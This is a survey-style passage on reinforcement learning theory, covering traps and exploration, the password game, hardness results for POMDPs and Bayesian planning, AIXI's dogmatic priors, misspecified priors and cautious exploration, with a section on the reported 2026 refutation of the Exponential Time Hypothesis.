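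Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on a similar task using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Only 4 of the 100 runs that began with a low probability of choosing E ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 that began with a high probability. The runs that started high also earned more reward. When the representation had ample room for all three features, every run ended up favouring E, whatever its starting probability.

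Their remedy is replay, which means continuing to train on stored experience of the neglected option. That experience needs enough weight for errors on the option to matter. In the example above, keeping E's weight above 44% makes it the branch with the higher reward, whatever the learner currently chooses. Shi and colleagues also prove a general condition that guarantees recovery. The weight it requires rises with the errors that no shared representation can avoid and falls as the better option's advantage grows. This condition is stricter than the example needs, since it would require a weight above 87.5%.

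Tests on public tasks gave mixed but mostly positive results. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, starting some training episodes at later stages improved success in 11 of 12 comparisons. Rebalancing stored experience raised one algorithm's average return on a simulated hopping robot from 177 to 206, but lowered another's from 40 to 29. Shi and colleagues caution that the gains on public tasks do not prove that overlapping features caused the original difficulty. The remedy also requires experience of the neglected option, which a learner cannot safely collect if that option might be a real trap.

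### What it costs to rule worlds out

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies only to a learner whose guarantee covers every computable environment, because its proof relies on the rival world in which one more trial leads to heaven. A learner whose hypothesis class excludes such worlds can stop exploring. For example, a learner that assumes a button has the same effect every time needs to press it only once, and one that assumes jumping off a cliff is fatal never needs to jump. Cohen and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper that Inq also keeps its guarantee with a smaller hypothesis class, as long as the class contains the true environment.

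A learner can also give up the guarantee without ruling anything out completely. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian learner that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the learner initially assigns a 50% probability to it never giving 1, and 25% to it giving 1 from the first step. Trying it once at the start, and keeping to the safe action if it fails, has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the learner becomes about 99% confident that it always will. Another trial would then be worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the learner stops trying it.

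If the action does start giving reward at step 101, the learner misses half the available reward at every later step and never finds out. A learner that excludes a world, or treats it as too unlikely to test, doesn't have to explore to check for it, but may lose reward forever if that world is the true one. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

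A learner can lose much more by wrongly ruling out traps than by wrongly ruling out undiscovered heavens. A learner designed for communicating MDPs rules out every world with a trap, so it has no reason to limit its exploration. If it is wrong, it may enter a trap while exploring, and Cohen and colleagues warn that such an algorithm can fail catastrophically in the real world. A learner that rules out undiscovered heavens risks only the reward it might have found there. For all computable environments, Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee stronger than matching a benchmark, such as a mentor's performance, that did not also doom the learner to destruction or incapacitation.

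## When is a world without irreversible mistakes still too slow to learn?

In a world without traps, a learner can explore everything and recover from any mistake, but it may still need an impractical amount of experience to do well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this with a game where the learner must guess a password.

### The password game

The learner sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and the password is a string of n digits. Each key press takes one step, and the screen shows the digits entered so far. If the nth digit completes the right password, the terminal unlocks and gives a reward of 1 per step, the only reward available, until the learner locks it again. If the n digits are wrong, the screen clears and the learner is back at the start.

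A wrong guess wastes only n steps, but it rules out only one string. If every password is equally likely at the start, the remaining ones stay equally likely after each wrong guess, so no order of guessing is better than any other. A learner that never repeats a guess needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 attempts on average. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so the average is about 524,000 attempts. At 20 steps each, that is about 10.5 million steps, or four months at one key press per second. A password of 40 digits would take nearly 700,000 years.

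The class of all 20-digit games is still learnable. A learner that runs for a billion steps loses only about 1% of the possible reward to the search, and one that runs longer loses a smaller share.

A passive learner could find an approximately correct rule among a million with about 336 labelled examples, because each example can eliminate a large share of the bad rules, whereas a failed password eliminates only one of a million candidates.

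### Why a short description does not help

The game has very little in it to learn. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world. Here K is n bits for the password plus a fixed number for the rules. A theorist might hope for a regret bound of the form

C · K^α · D^β · T^δ,

where D is the diameter, T is the length of the run, and the other letters are constants, with δ below 1. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why this seems reasonable. In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is another measure of how much there is to learn and comes to only 20 bits for a 20-digit password. (The bandit result also depends on the number of levers. In the password game, each complete guess acts like a separate lever, so there are a million of them.)

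No bound of this form can hold for the password game. Its diameter is 2n − 1, because a learner that has entered a wrong first digit must enter n − 1 more digits to return to the start, and then n correct ones. So K and D both grow only in proportion to n. In 2ⁿ steps, the learner completes at most 2ⁿ/n attempts, so it has at most a 1/n chance of finding the password. Its regret, averaged over all passwords, is therefore close to 2ⁿ units. The proposed bound is a polynomial in n times 2^(δn) with δ below 1, so the regret exceeds it for large enough n.

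For example, suppose the bound were K · D · √T, with 40 digits and another 300 bits for the rules. Over 2⁴⁰ steps, that bound would limit regret to about 28 billion units, but the learner's average regret is at least 1.07 trillion.

Bounds that depend on the number of states are consistent with this. Each string the screen can show is a separate state, so the 20-digit game has about a million states. The UCRL2 bound, which is proportional to the number of states, is correct but very loose here, and guarantees nothing until about 10²⁰ steps have passed.

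### What feedback changes

Suppose the terminal instead rejects the first wrong digit at once and returns the learner to the start. With only two keys, a rejected 0 shows that the right digit is 1, so each rejection reveals one digit. The learner can be rejected at most 20 times on a 20-digit password, so it succeeds by the 21st attempt. It needs at most 230 steps, and 125 on average, compared with 10.5 million in the original game.

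The password is still 20 bits long. In the original game, the learner gets only about 0.00002 bits of information on average from the first attempt, because that attempt will almost certainly fail. If the game instead rejects a wrong digit immediately, the learner gets one bit from each digit it tests.

The terminal could also check the digits in blocks, which gives cases in between. With blocks of five, each block has 32 possibilities, so the learner fails at most 31 times per block and needs at most 125 attempts in total. With blocks of ten, it may need 2,047. The maximum number of attempts grows exponentially with block length but only linearly with the number of blocks.

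No formula based only on description length, diameter and number of states could explain this. A panel of 20 switches, each of which adds 1/20 to the reward per step while it is in its right position, also has about a million states, a diameter of 20 and 20 unknown bits. But the learner can flip each switch once and see whether the reward goes up or down, so it finds the best arrangement after about 20 flips.

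Another response is to change the standard the learner is compared with. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes treating the password as random, like a coin toss, rather than as a fact the learner should be expected to learn. The learner would then be compared with a policy that knows the rules of the game but must also search for the password. It is difficult to decide which unknowns to treat as random, because if all of them were, any Bayes-optimal learner would have zero regret. The essay suggests splitting the shortest description of the world into a structured part and a random part, with the aim of finding a regret bound that is exponential only in the length of the random part. It proposes this as a research direction and does not prove such a bound.

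### When the learner cannot see the state

The password game has so many states because each string counts as one. A shorter description of the same game tracks only the current position and whether every digit so far has been right, which takes 2H states for H digits. If the learner could see whether its digits so far were right, it would be playing the game with immediate rejection, but the original game hides this. A world with very few states can therefore take exponentially long to learn when the states are hidden, as they are in a POMDP.

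Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved this for episodes of H steps with A actions to choose from at each step. For any learning algorithm, there is a world with just 2H hidden states in which the algorithm has at most a two-thirds chance of finding a policy within ε of the best until it has seen about

A^H / ε²

episodes. With two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 million episodes, ignoring a constant factor. Chance plays no part in how the states change in these worlds. The learner also gets a reset after every episode, so starting over, which solved the problem of traps, doesn't solve this one.

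Krishnamurthy and colleagues then asked what advance knowledge would help. They considered two kinds:

- The learner might need to compete only with reactive policies, which choose each action from the current observation alone.
- The learner might have a finite list of candidate functions for predicting future reward, one of which is correct.

Either kind alone leaves the exponential bound in place, but the two together remove it, at least when the state changes are deterministic. With both, the learner knows that some function on its list predicts the best achievable future reward from the current observation and action alone. This is a natural assumption for a robot whose camera images show where it is, even if it has never seen most of those images before.

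With this assumption, the learner can check a candidate function at every step. The function's current prediction should equal the next reward plus its prediction one step later, so a mistake shows up near where it occurs instead of only at the end of the episode. The assumption fails in the password game because the same screen can appear whether or not the hidden state is still on the correct path.

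The resulting algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

M · A² · H⁶ · log N / ε³,

where M is the largest number of hidden states at any one step and N is the number of candidate functions. The number of different observations doesn't matter. The powers are large, so the gain appears only in long episodes. With two states per step, two actions, 2^H candidates and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about seven trillion episodes for H = 20, far more than the 100 million above. For H = 100 it gives about 10¹⁸, against 10³² for the exponential bound.

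Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, found a different condition that works even when the states change partly by chance. The observations must carry a reasonable amount of information about the hidden state. Specifically, there must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the smallest singular value of the table of observation probabilities must be at least α. A positive α means different mixtures of hidden states always produce different distributions of observations, and a larger α means the learner can tell them apart with less data.

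Even an unreliable clue can be enough to find the password. Suppose a lamp on the terminal shows green 60% of the time when every digit so far is right and 40% of the time otherwise. To test a digit, the learner can enter the digits it has already settled, followed by the new one, 200 times and see which color is more common. This gives the wrong answer about 0.2% of the time. Testing all 20 digits takes 4,000 attempts and finds the password with a probability of about 96%.

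Under Jin and colleagues' condition, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best without having to learn a complete description of the world. The number of episodes it needs grows as 1/ε² and polynomially in the other quantities, including 1/α. If either half of the condition is missing, some worlds require on the order of A^(H−1) episodes for even a one in two chance of coming within 1/4 of the best reward. Jin and colleagues also point out that without some such extra structure, the exponential sample complexity of Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's method for learning without resets is unavoidable.

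Learning can also be slow because evidence about a hidden state comes late. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) considers worlds where the learner needs several steps of observations to get this evidence. If it needs m steps and has A actions to choose from, some worlds require on the order of A^(m−1) samples. With two actions, this is 16 for five steps and about 524,000 for 20. The proof uses a "lock", a world that gives the same blank observation until the last step. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) uses a similar lock in its hard cases, with two hidden states and an unknown sequence of correct actions.

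### A general measure of difficulty

All these examples depend on how much a learner must lose to find something out. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduces a general measure of this, the decision-estimation coefficient. It applies to any problem in which a learner repeatedly makes a decision and observes the outcome. Choosing a policy for an episode counts as one decision.

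At each round the learner has a working model of the world, M̄, based on what it has seen. It chooses a decision π at random from some distribution p, and then the worst world M in the hypothesis class determines the result. The coefficient for that working model is

dec(λ) = min over p of max over M of E[regret of π in M − λ · d²(M(π), M̄(π))].

Here d² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the outcome's distribution differs between M and M̄. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they do not overlap. The number λ is the amount of regret the learner will accept per unit of evidence against its working model. A small coefficient means the learner can choose so that, in every world in the class, it either loses little or learns a lot.

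The password game shows how this works. Treat each complete guess as a decision, with a reward of 1 if it is right, and add to the class a broken terminal that no password can open. Let the broken terminal be the working model. If there are N passwords, the learner can do no better than choose among them uniformly. Its regret is then 1 − 1/N in any world with a working password, and it sees something that a broken terminal couldn't produce only with probability 1/N. So

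dec(λ) = 1 − (1 + 2λ)/N.

For 20 digits, the coefficient is still 0.998 when λ is 1,000, and it doesn't reach zero until λ is about 524,000. If the terminals rejected wrong digits immediately, the broken one would reject every first digit. A random first digit is right half the time, and the working terminal would then accept it, which would identify it as the working one. The same choice of p now gives 1 − 1/N − λ, so the coefficient is zero by the time λ reaches 1.

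It follows from the definition that a learner choosing this way has a total regret over T rounds of at most

T · dec(λ) + λ · (total estimation error),

if dec(λ) stands for the largest coefficient among its working models. The estimation error is the sum of the squared distances between the working models' predictions and the truth. For a finite class, a good estimator can keep it to about the logarithm of the number of models, as in the bound for labelled examples. The factor λ is the extra price that a learner pays for having to act to get its data. In a bandit with A levers, the coefficient is about A/λ, and choosing λ near √(AT) gives a regret of order √(AT), apart from the estimation error.

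Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound, in terms of the coefficient, on the regret of any algorithm. This bound matches their upper bound except for the estimation error, and it reproduces essentially all the hardness results previously known for reinforcement learning. It also shows that some worlds that look simple are hard to learn. Suppose the future reward of each action, under the best policy, is a weighted sum of d known features. Learning the weights takes about d observations when the state changes are deterministic, but when they are random the lower bound is of order 2^d, which is about a billion for 30 features.

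The theory assumes that each round starts afresh, and the available bounds are sometimes weaker for a single run without resets. The essay *dimensional regret without resets* reports a bound for deterministic worlds that depends on the prior's entropy and its "prediction dimension". Average regret falls as the square root of 1 − γ with a reset after each episode, but only as the cube root without resets. For an effective horizon of a million steps, and ignoring constants, regret without resets is 1% of the possible reward instead of 0.1%. A different technique recovered the square root without resets, even for worlds that involve chance, but its bound no longer shrinks when the prior has less entropy.

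### Worlds too complicated to model exactly

Foster and colleagues also assume that the hypothesis class contains the true world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic because the physical world is far too complicated for a learner to model exactly. They allow a model to give a set of probability distributions for the outcome of each action. At each step nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed, but only a range of possibilities for what a person in the kitchen does next.

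The standard for regret here is the best reward that the model guarantees. Suppose one lever pays between 40% and 60% of the time, with the rate varying arbitrarily within that range, and another always pays 45% of the time. The first lever guarantees 0.4 per pull and the second 0.45, so the learner must average about 0.45. It incurs no regret for missing a stretch in which the first lever pays 60%. If the learner had to match the best action in hindsight, its regret in some such worlds would be exponential in the length of an episode.

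Appel and Kosoy adapt the coefficient to this setting. A model now counts as hard to distinguish from the learner's beliefs if its sets come close to containing everything those beliefs predict. Their upper and lower bounds on regret are further apart than those for ordinary models, but close enough to determine which classes a learner can learn with regret that grows no faster than T^α for some α < 1. For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they obtain regret of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm may take impractically long to run, and they leave open whether a fast one could also achieve regret of order √T.

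### Enough data but too much computation

The exponential lower bounds on experience hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because it can't deduce a password it has no evidence about. The bounds also don't depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

In other problems the learner has plenty of data but no practical way to use it. A well-known example is learning parity with noise, where the learner must identify a secret subset of 100 positions. It sees random 100-bit strings and, for each one, an answer saying whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even, but 10% of the answers are wrong. Each answer carries about half a bit of information, so a few hundred strings are enough to determine the subset. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, too many to check one by one, and no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.

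Jin and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the parameters of certain hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs with no choice of action, is at least as hard as this. They add that a learner may not need those parameters to act well, so the result doesn't by itself show that learning to act well is hard.

Planning can be computationally hard even when the world is fully known. Finding the best policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard when the worlds may contain traps. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method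 can find a near-optimal strategy against an opponent using a standard learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. The shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Some of the positive results in this section have the same weakness. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm needs few episodes but has to go through its whole list of candidate functions. Jin and colleagues' main algorithm includes an optimisation step that may take more than polynomial time, but their second algorithm is efficient in both episodes and computation when the state changes are deterministic.

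### The refuted hypothesis

Some results on the running time of planning and learning algorithms rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT that is stronger than P ≠ NP. In 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether some choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

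In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved the exponential time hypothesis false. The Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power n · log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input.

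Any lower bound whose proof assumed ETH is now unproven. The Computational Complexity post gives examples from graph theory and geometry, such as the claim that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a large network much faster than by trying every set of k. The post points out that such claims may still be true. The results on planning and learning that relied on ETH are likewise unproven but may still be true.

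The other barriers to planning and learning described here do not assume ETH. The lower bounds on experience assume nothing about computation. The NP-hardness results require only that P differs from NP, which remains an open question, and the PSPACE result is a theorem about how the problem compares with others. The hardness of learning parity with noise is a separate assumption, of the kind used in cryptography. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every NP problem. For example, it doesn't improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

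A slightly weaker hypothesis could also replace ETH in many proofs. The new algorithm does not rule out the conjecture that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.99) steps. If that conjecture is true, a proof that used ETH only through a compact translation from 3-SAT would still give almost the same bound. The refutation has not yet made any instance easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

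## What can a learner do with prior knowledge alone?

Kosoy observes that a learner cannot overcome the problem of traps without some prior knowledge of its environment. This knowledge exists for any task that people can already do, and the difficulty is giving it to the learner. One way is to write it down as a prior and let the learner follow the Bayes-optimal policy.

### The best policy when regret cannot vanish

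A Bayes-optimal policy can exist even if the class is unlearnable. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one exists whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the learner has finitely many possible actions and observations. These conditions do not exclude traps.

Suppose the learner in the two-button world has reason to believe that environment 1, where A leads to heaven, is 99 times as likely as environment 2, where A leads to hell. The Bayes-optimal policy presses A. Its expected reward is 99% of the maximum, which is the highest any policy can achieve. The expected loss is 10 units over 1,000 steps and 10,000 units over a million steps.

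The 1% loss is an average over environment 1, where the learner loses nothing, and environment 2, where it loses everything. If A is the good button in 99 of every 100 such worlds, 99 of every 100 learners with this policy reach heaven. If the prior is badly wrong, the same policy may fail almost every time.

When every world has a positive prior probability, a Bayes-optimal policy is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in another. But Pareto optimality rules out very few policies. "Press A" and "press B" are both Pareto optimal in the two-button world, and Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy that seems inferior to a rival, the class contains a world that sends the learner to heaven for following that policy where the two first differ, and to hell for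 following the rival.

### A harmless test

Suppose the learner also has a third button that tests the other two. Each test takes one step, earns nothing and points to the good button with 90% probability, independently of earlier tests. Each result multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the button it indicates. If the learner starts from even odds, five agreeing results give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, so the learner can press the indicated button with about a 0.002% risk that it is the wrong one.

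Because the results will not always agree, the learner can keep testing until one button is ahead by k results. This takes about 1.25 × k tests on average, and the chance of choosing the wrong button is 1/(9ᵏ + 1). If the learner waits for a lead of four in a life of 1,000 steps, the expected loss is about 5 units, or 0.5%. For a lead of seven in a life of a million steps, it is about 9 units, or 0.0009%. As with the repeated clues described earlier, the percentage lost goes to zero as the life gets longer, so the class is learnable despite its traps.

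The prior affects how many tests are worth making. A learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of A would still favour A by 11 to 1 after one result against A, and by 11 to 9 after two. It would take a third such result to change its mind. If the learner could make no more than two tests, they could not change its choice, and its expected loss would stay at 1%.

The learner also has to know that the test is harmless. Suppose the class includes a third world, in which A leads to heaven but pressing the test button leads to hell. The learner's first press must be A, B or the test, and each leads to hell in one of the three worlds. The learner must choose at least one of them with probability 1/3 or more, so its regret is at least 1/3 in some world, and the class is unlearnable again. A Bayes-optimal learner that gives the third world a probability of one in a million would still press the test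 button if it had a long life ahead, but a longer life would not remove that small risk.

### Which priors with traps are learnable?

Vanessa Kosoy claims that priors over worlds with traps are usually unlearnable, but that some are learnable. The harmless test proves that learnable ones exist. The claim that such priors are usually unlearnable is not a theorem, because "usually" has no exact meaning here. The two-button argument proves only that some are unlearnable.

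*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two card games in which the player can gather evidence safely but must make one irreversible decision. In the first, a card is missing from a standard deck. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, but may guess the missing card only once. A player who waits until all 51 remaining cards have appeared is certain to guess correctly. This takes about 230 draws on average.

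In the second game, somebody has added a duplicate of one card, and the player must guess which. The duplicated card appears twice as often as any other in the long run, so the player can guess the card drawn most often. About 2,700 draws are enough for a 99% chance of guessing correctly, and more draws bring the chance as close to 100% as the player likes. No number of draws can make the answer certain, because another card might have appeared most often by luck.

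Chatterjee and colleagues call a game of the second kind "limit-sure winning", meaning that for every ε > 0, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − ε in every world on the list. If winning leads to heaven, losing leads to hell, and a player who knew the world could always win, limit-sure winning is the same as learnability. A player who had to guess immediately would have only a 1 in 52 chance.

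### How hard is the calculation?

Finding the best policy was easy in these examples, but it can be very hard in general. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) studied how to protect a threatened population of Gouldian finches in northern Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the birds might respond to four actions against threats such as feral cats and unsuitable fire and grazing regimes. Managers of an endangered species may be unable to run repeated experiments to find out which model is right. With only two population states and four models, a standard exact method took almost six minutes to plan five steps ahead.

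Chadès and colleagues proved that, given a list of possible MDPs and a fixed finite horizon, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold. Because this result is about exact answers, it does not settle whether a fast method could find a nearly optimal policy.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the stronger claim that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, including for a small number of deterministic worlds. The earlier post *computational complexity of rl with traps* had posed this as an open question. An update to the post reports that an outside answer more or less settled it by showing that the problem is NP-hard if the permitted error is below some constant divided by the number of hypotheses.

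A result of this kind has a short proof that turns a 3-SAT problem into a set of worlds. In every world, the learner walks down a corridor with one junction for each variable, turning left for "true" and right for "false". Each condition has its own world, and all the worlds are equally likely. The first turn that meets the world's condition takes the learner to heaven. If no turn meets it, the learner goes to hell after the last junction.

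A learner can reach heaven by making the right turn at any one of three junctions, which is easy if it knows its world. Without that knowledge, it observes only that it is still in the corridor, so its policy amounts to choosing a value for every variable in advance. Its chance of reaching heaven is the share of conditions that those values meet.

If some choice of values meets all m conditions, the learner can reach heaven in every world, so the class is learnable. If no choice does, every policy has an average regret of at least 1/m, so the class is unlearnable. A fast method for checking whether such a class is learnable, or for calculating the best expected reward to within 1/(3m), would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This makes both tasks NP-hard, even though each world is deterministic and has only two more states than there are variables.

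Allowing a larger error does not necessarily make the problem easy. If each condition fails for one of the eight combinations of its three variables, a learner that turns at random reaches heaven 7/8 of the time. By a standard theorem about 3-SAT, no polynomial-time method can reliably beat 7/8 by any fixed margin unless P = NP, even when a perfect choice of values exists.

The "small number" of worlds in these results must be able to grow with the problem. In a deterministic world with visible states, each observation either rules out a hypothesis or is consistent with it, so the learner's knowledge is just the set of hypotheses that remain. Ten hypotheses give at most 1,023 such sets, few enough for a computer to plan for each one in every state, but 100 hypotheses give up to about 10³⁰.

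Chatterjee and colleagues proved that checking learnability, by deciding whether a list of MDPs is limit-sure winning, is PSPACE-complete, a stronger result than NP-hardness. When the number of MDPs is fixed, the problem takes polynomial time, even if chance is involved. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) had proved that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a learner can reach a goal with certainty in every world on a list, as in the missing-card game. A policy that does so may need memory exponential in the number of worlds.

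Without traps, a learner can more easily approach Bayes-optimal performance. If the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, Thompson sampling runs in polynomial time, and its expected reward approaches the best possible as the learner's lifetime increases. The learner doesn't have to plan for its uncertainty because it acts at each stage as if it knew the true world.

This shortcut fails when there are traps. In the two-button world with a harmless test, whichever world the learner picks, it acts as if the good button were already known and presses it without testing. At even odds, it loses half the possible reward on average, while the Bayes-optimal learner loses almost nothing. At 99 to 1 with no test available, a learner using the shortcut presses B once in a hundred times, for an expected loss of 1.98%, nearly twice the minimum.

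### A prior that forbids exploration

A Bayes-optimal policy also depends on where the prior comes from. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is designed to work without special knowledge. It usually gives each computable environment a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore gets about a thousandth of the prior probability.

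The length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). This matters little for prediction, because switching languages changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant. But Leike and Hutter proved that for a learner that acts, the choice can determine whether it performs well or badly.

Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as "always pull Lever 1". They begin with an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind and add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the learner follows π. If the learner ever departs from π, this environment gives it no reward again. The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets ε/2, so their relative probabilities are

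1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.05, AIXI is about 95% sure that any departure from π leads to hell. It therefore expects at most 0.048 from departing, even if the ordinary prior predicts the maximum reward. It expects as much from following π as it would under the ordinary prior, because both parts of its prior make the same predictions about π. AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. For example, it may keep pulling a lever that gives a reward 10% of the time when the next lever always gives one.

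Experience cannot weaken this fear while the learner obeys, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations and so their relative probabilities never change. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, it can earn a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

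The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive probability. Bayes-optimal policies learn every countable class that is learnable, but the class of all computable environments is not learnable, so the theorem does not apply here. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extended the construction to classes that do not contain the mixed environment used in the original proof. The extended construction pairs each environment with a near-copy that punishes any departure from π, and gives the copy much more weight.

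Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they found no objective test that excludes them. One possible test requires that a short program can translate between the chosen language and a standard one. The dogmatic language might pass this test, because with ε = 0.05 it needs only five extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary language. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, which may also be short. The test also requires someone to choose the standard language.

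The fear matters less in some settings. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the prospect of a lifetime in hell cannot affect its choices. AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter mention another exception for the class of ergodic MDPs, where no action permanently cuts the learner off from any state. A Bayes-optimal learner that becomes ever more farsighted eventually acts as well as possible in every world in that class.

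Extra exploration can also overcome a dogmatic prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for this. But a learner that explores this way tests whether an action leads to hell by taking it, and so risks ending up there. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to explore even when its own beliefs imply that doing so is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

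### When the true world is missing from the class

So far, the learner has always given the true world some prior probability, however small. In practice, it usually cannot, not least because the world may contain the learner itself. Even AIXI, which considers all computable worlds, can leave out the true one, because no computer can run AIXI and a world that contains a second AIXI therefore might not be computable.

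*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how a Bayes-optimal learner can fail even without traps. The learner has a good action and a bad one, and the bad one always incurs a loss. One of the two possible observations also incurs a loss. The learner's actions don't actually affect what it observes, so it should always take the good action. But its prior includes worlds where the bad action makes the loss-free observation more likely.

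The learner experiments and finds no connection between its actions and its observations. Then it notices that its observations repeatedly spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the learner's actions have not mattered so far, but promises a long run of good observations if the learner takes the bad action until a certain turn. The learner does so, but the good observations never come. A new message apologises for the lie and makes another promise for a later turn.

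Under a suitable prior, the learner obeys again. The broken promise has ruled out one hypothesis, but another predicted both the new message and a real reward. Every other hypothesis in the class makes the new message extremely unlikely, so seeing it makes the one that predicted it highly probable. The learner stops only when the promised reward is too far in the future to be worth waiting for. By then it has taken the bad action for a fixed share of its expected life. If that share were 10%, it would lose 100 steps in a life of 1,000 and 100,000 steps in a life of a million.

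In every hypothesis in this class, consequences last for a limited time, so the class contains no traps and is learnable. The learner fails because the true world, which sends false messages forever, is not in the class. The essay acknowledges that the example seems to need a contrived prior. Under a prior that favours short programs, a world that rewards obedience should not be much more likely than one that rewards doing the opposite.

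A few positive results cover narrow cases. If the learner knows that its actions cannot affect its observations, and some hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability, a Bayes-optimal policy never takes an action that is worse than another whatever the observation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also cites a proof that one version of prediction with a prior favoring short programs eventually learns a computable pattern in part of a sequence, even if the rest follows no computable rule. Its research goals include a similar guarantee for learners that take actions.

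### Learning by reasoning

A learner that cannot safely experiment on the world may still be able to experiment with calculations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes "metacognitive agents", which act in the outside world and also run programs, learning about their outputs by trial and error. The proposal assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm. This assumption is plausible for ordinary calculation, but it would fail if the time spent running a program were fatal.

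In the corridor, for example, such a learner could stand at the first junction and check choices of values against the list of conditions, since a wrong choice in a calculation does not send it to hell. With 20 variables, it could try all roughly one million combinations. With 100, it would have to discover patterns that make good choices easier to find, and it might not succeed because the problem is NP-hard. If it found a good choice, it would use it to act nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy.

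Some parts of the essay's proposal rest on established theorems. The essay suggests starting with methods for learning automata that use membership and equivalence queries, as Angluin's learner does. Angluin's learner needs only a polynomial number of these queries. A learner can test an automaton on a given input by running a program, and can use its own failed predictions as counterexamples, as Schapire's robot does.

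The essay proves no regret bound for metacognitive agents and gives no complete algorithm. It leaves open which patterns in calculations such a learner could discover efficiently and, as a separate problem, how to find good approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy.

Reasoning alone cannot solve the two-button problem, but it could help a metacognitive agent notice that a harmless test exists and work out how many results to collect before taking an irreversible action.

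## How far can cautious exploration go without help?

A learner learns more from a harmless test if the result is also evidence about actions it has not tried. On a hillside, for example, nearly level ground seldom turns into a cliff within one step. Methods for safe exploration rely on this kind of regularity. The learner begins with a safe set, the states and actions it already knows do not lead into a trap. It takes measurements there and uses them to certify neighbouring states as safe before it visits them.

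### Enlarging a safe set

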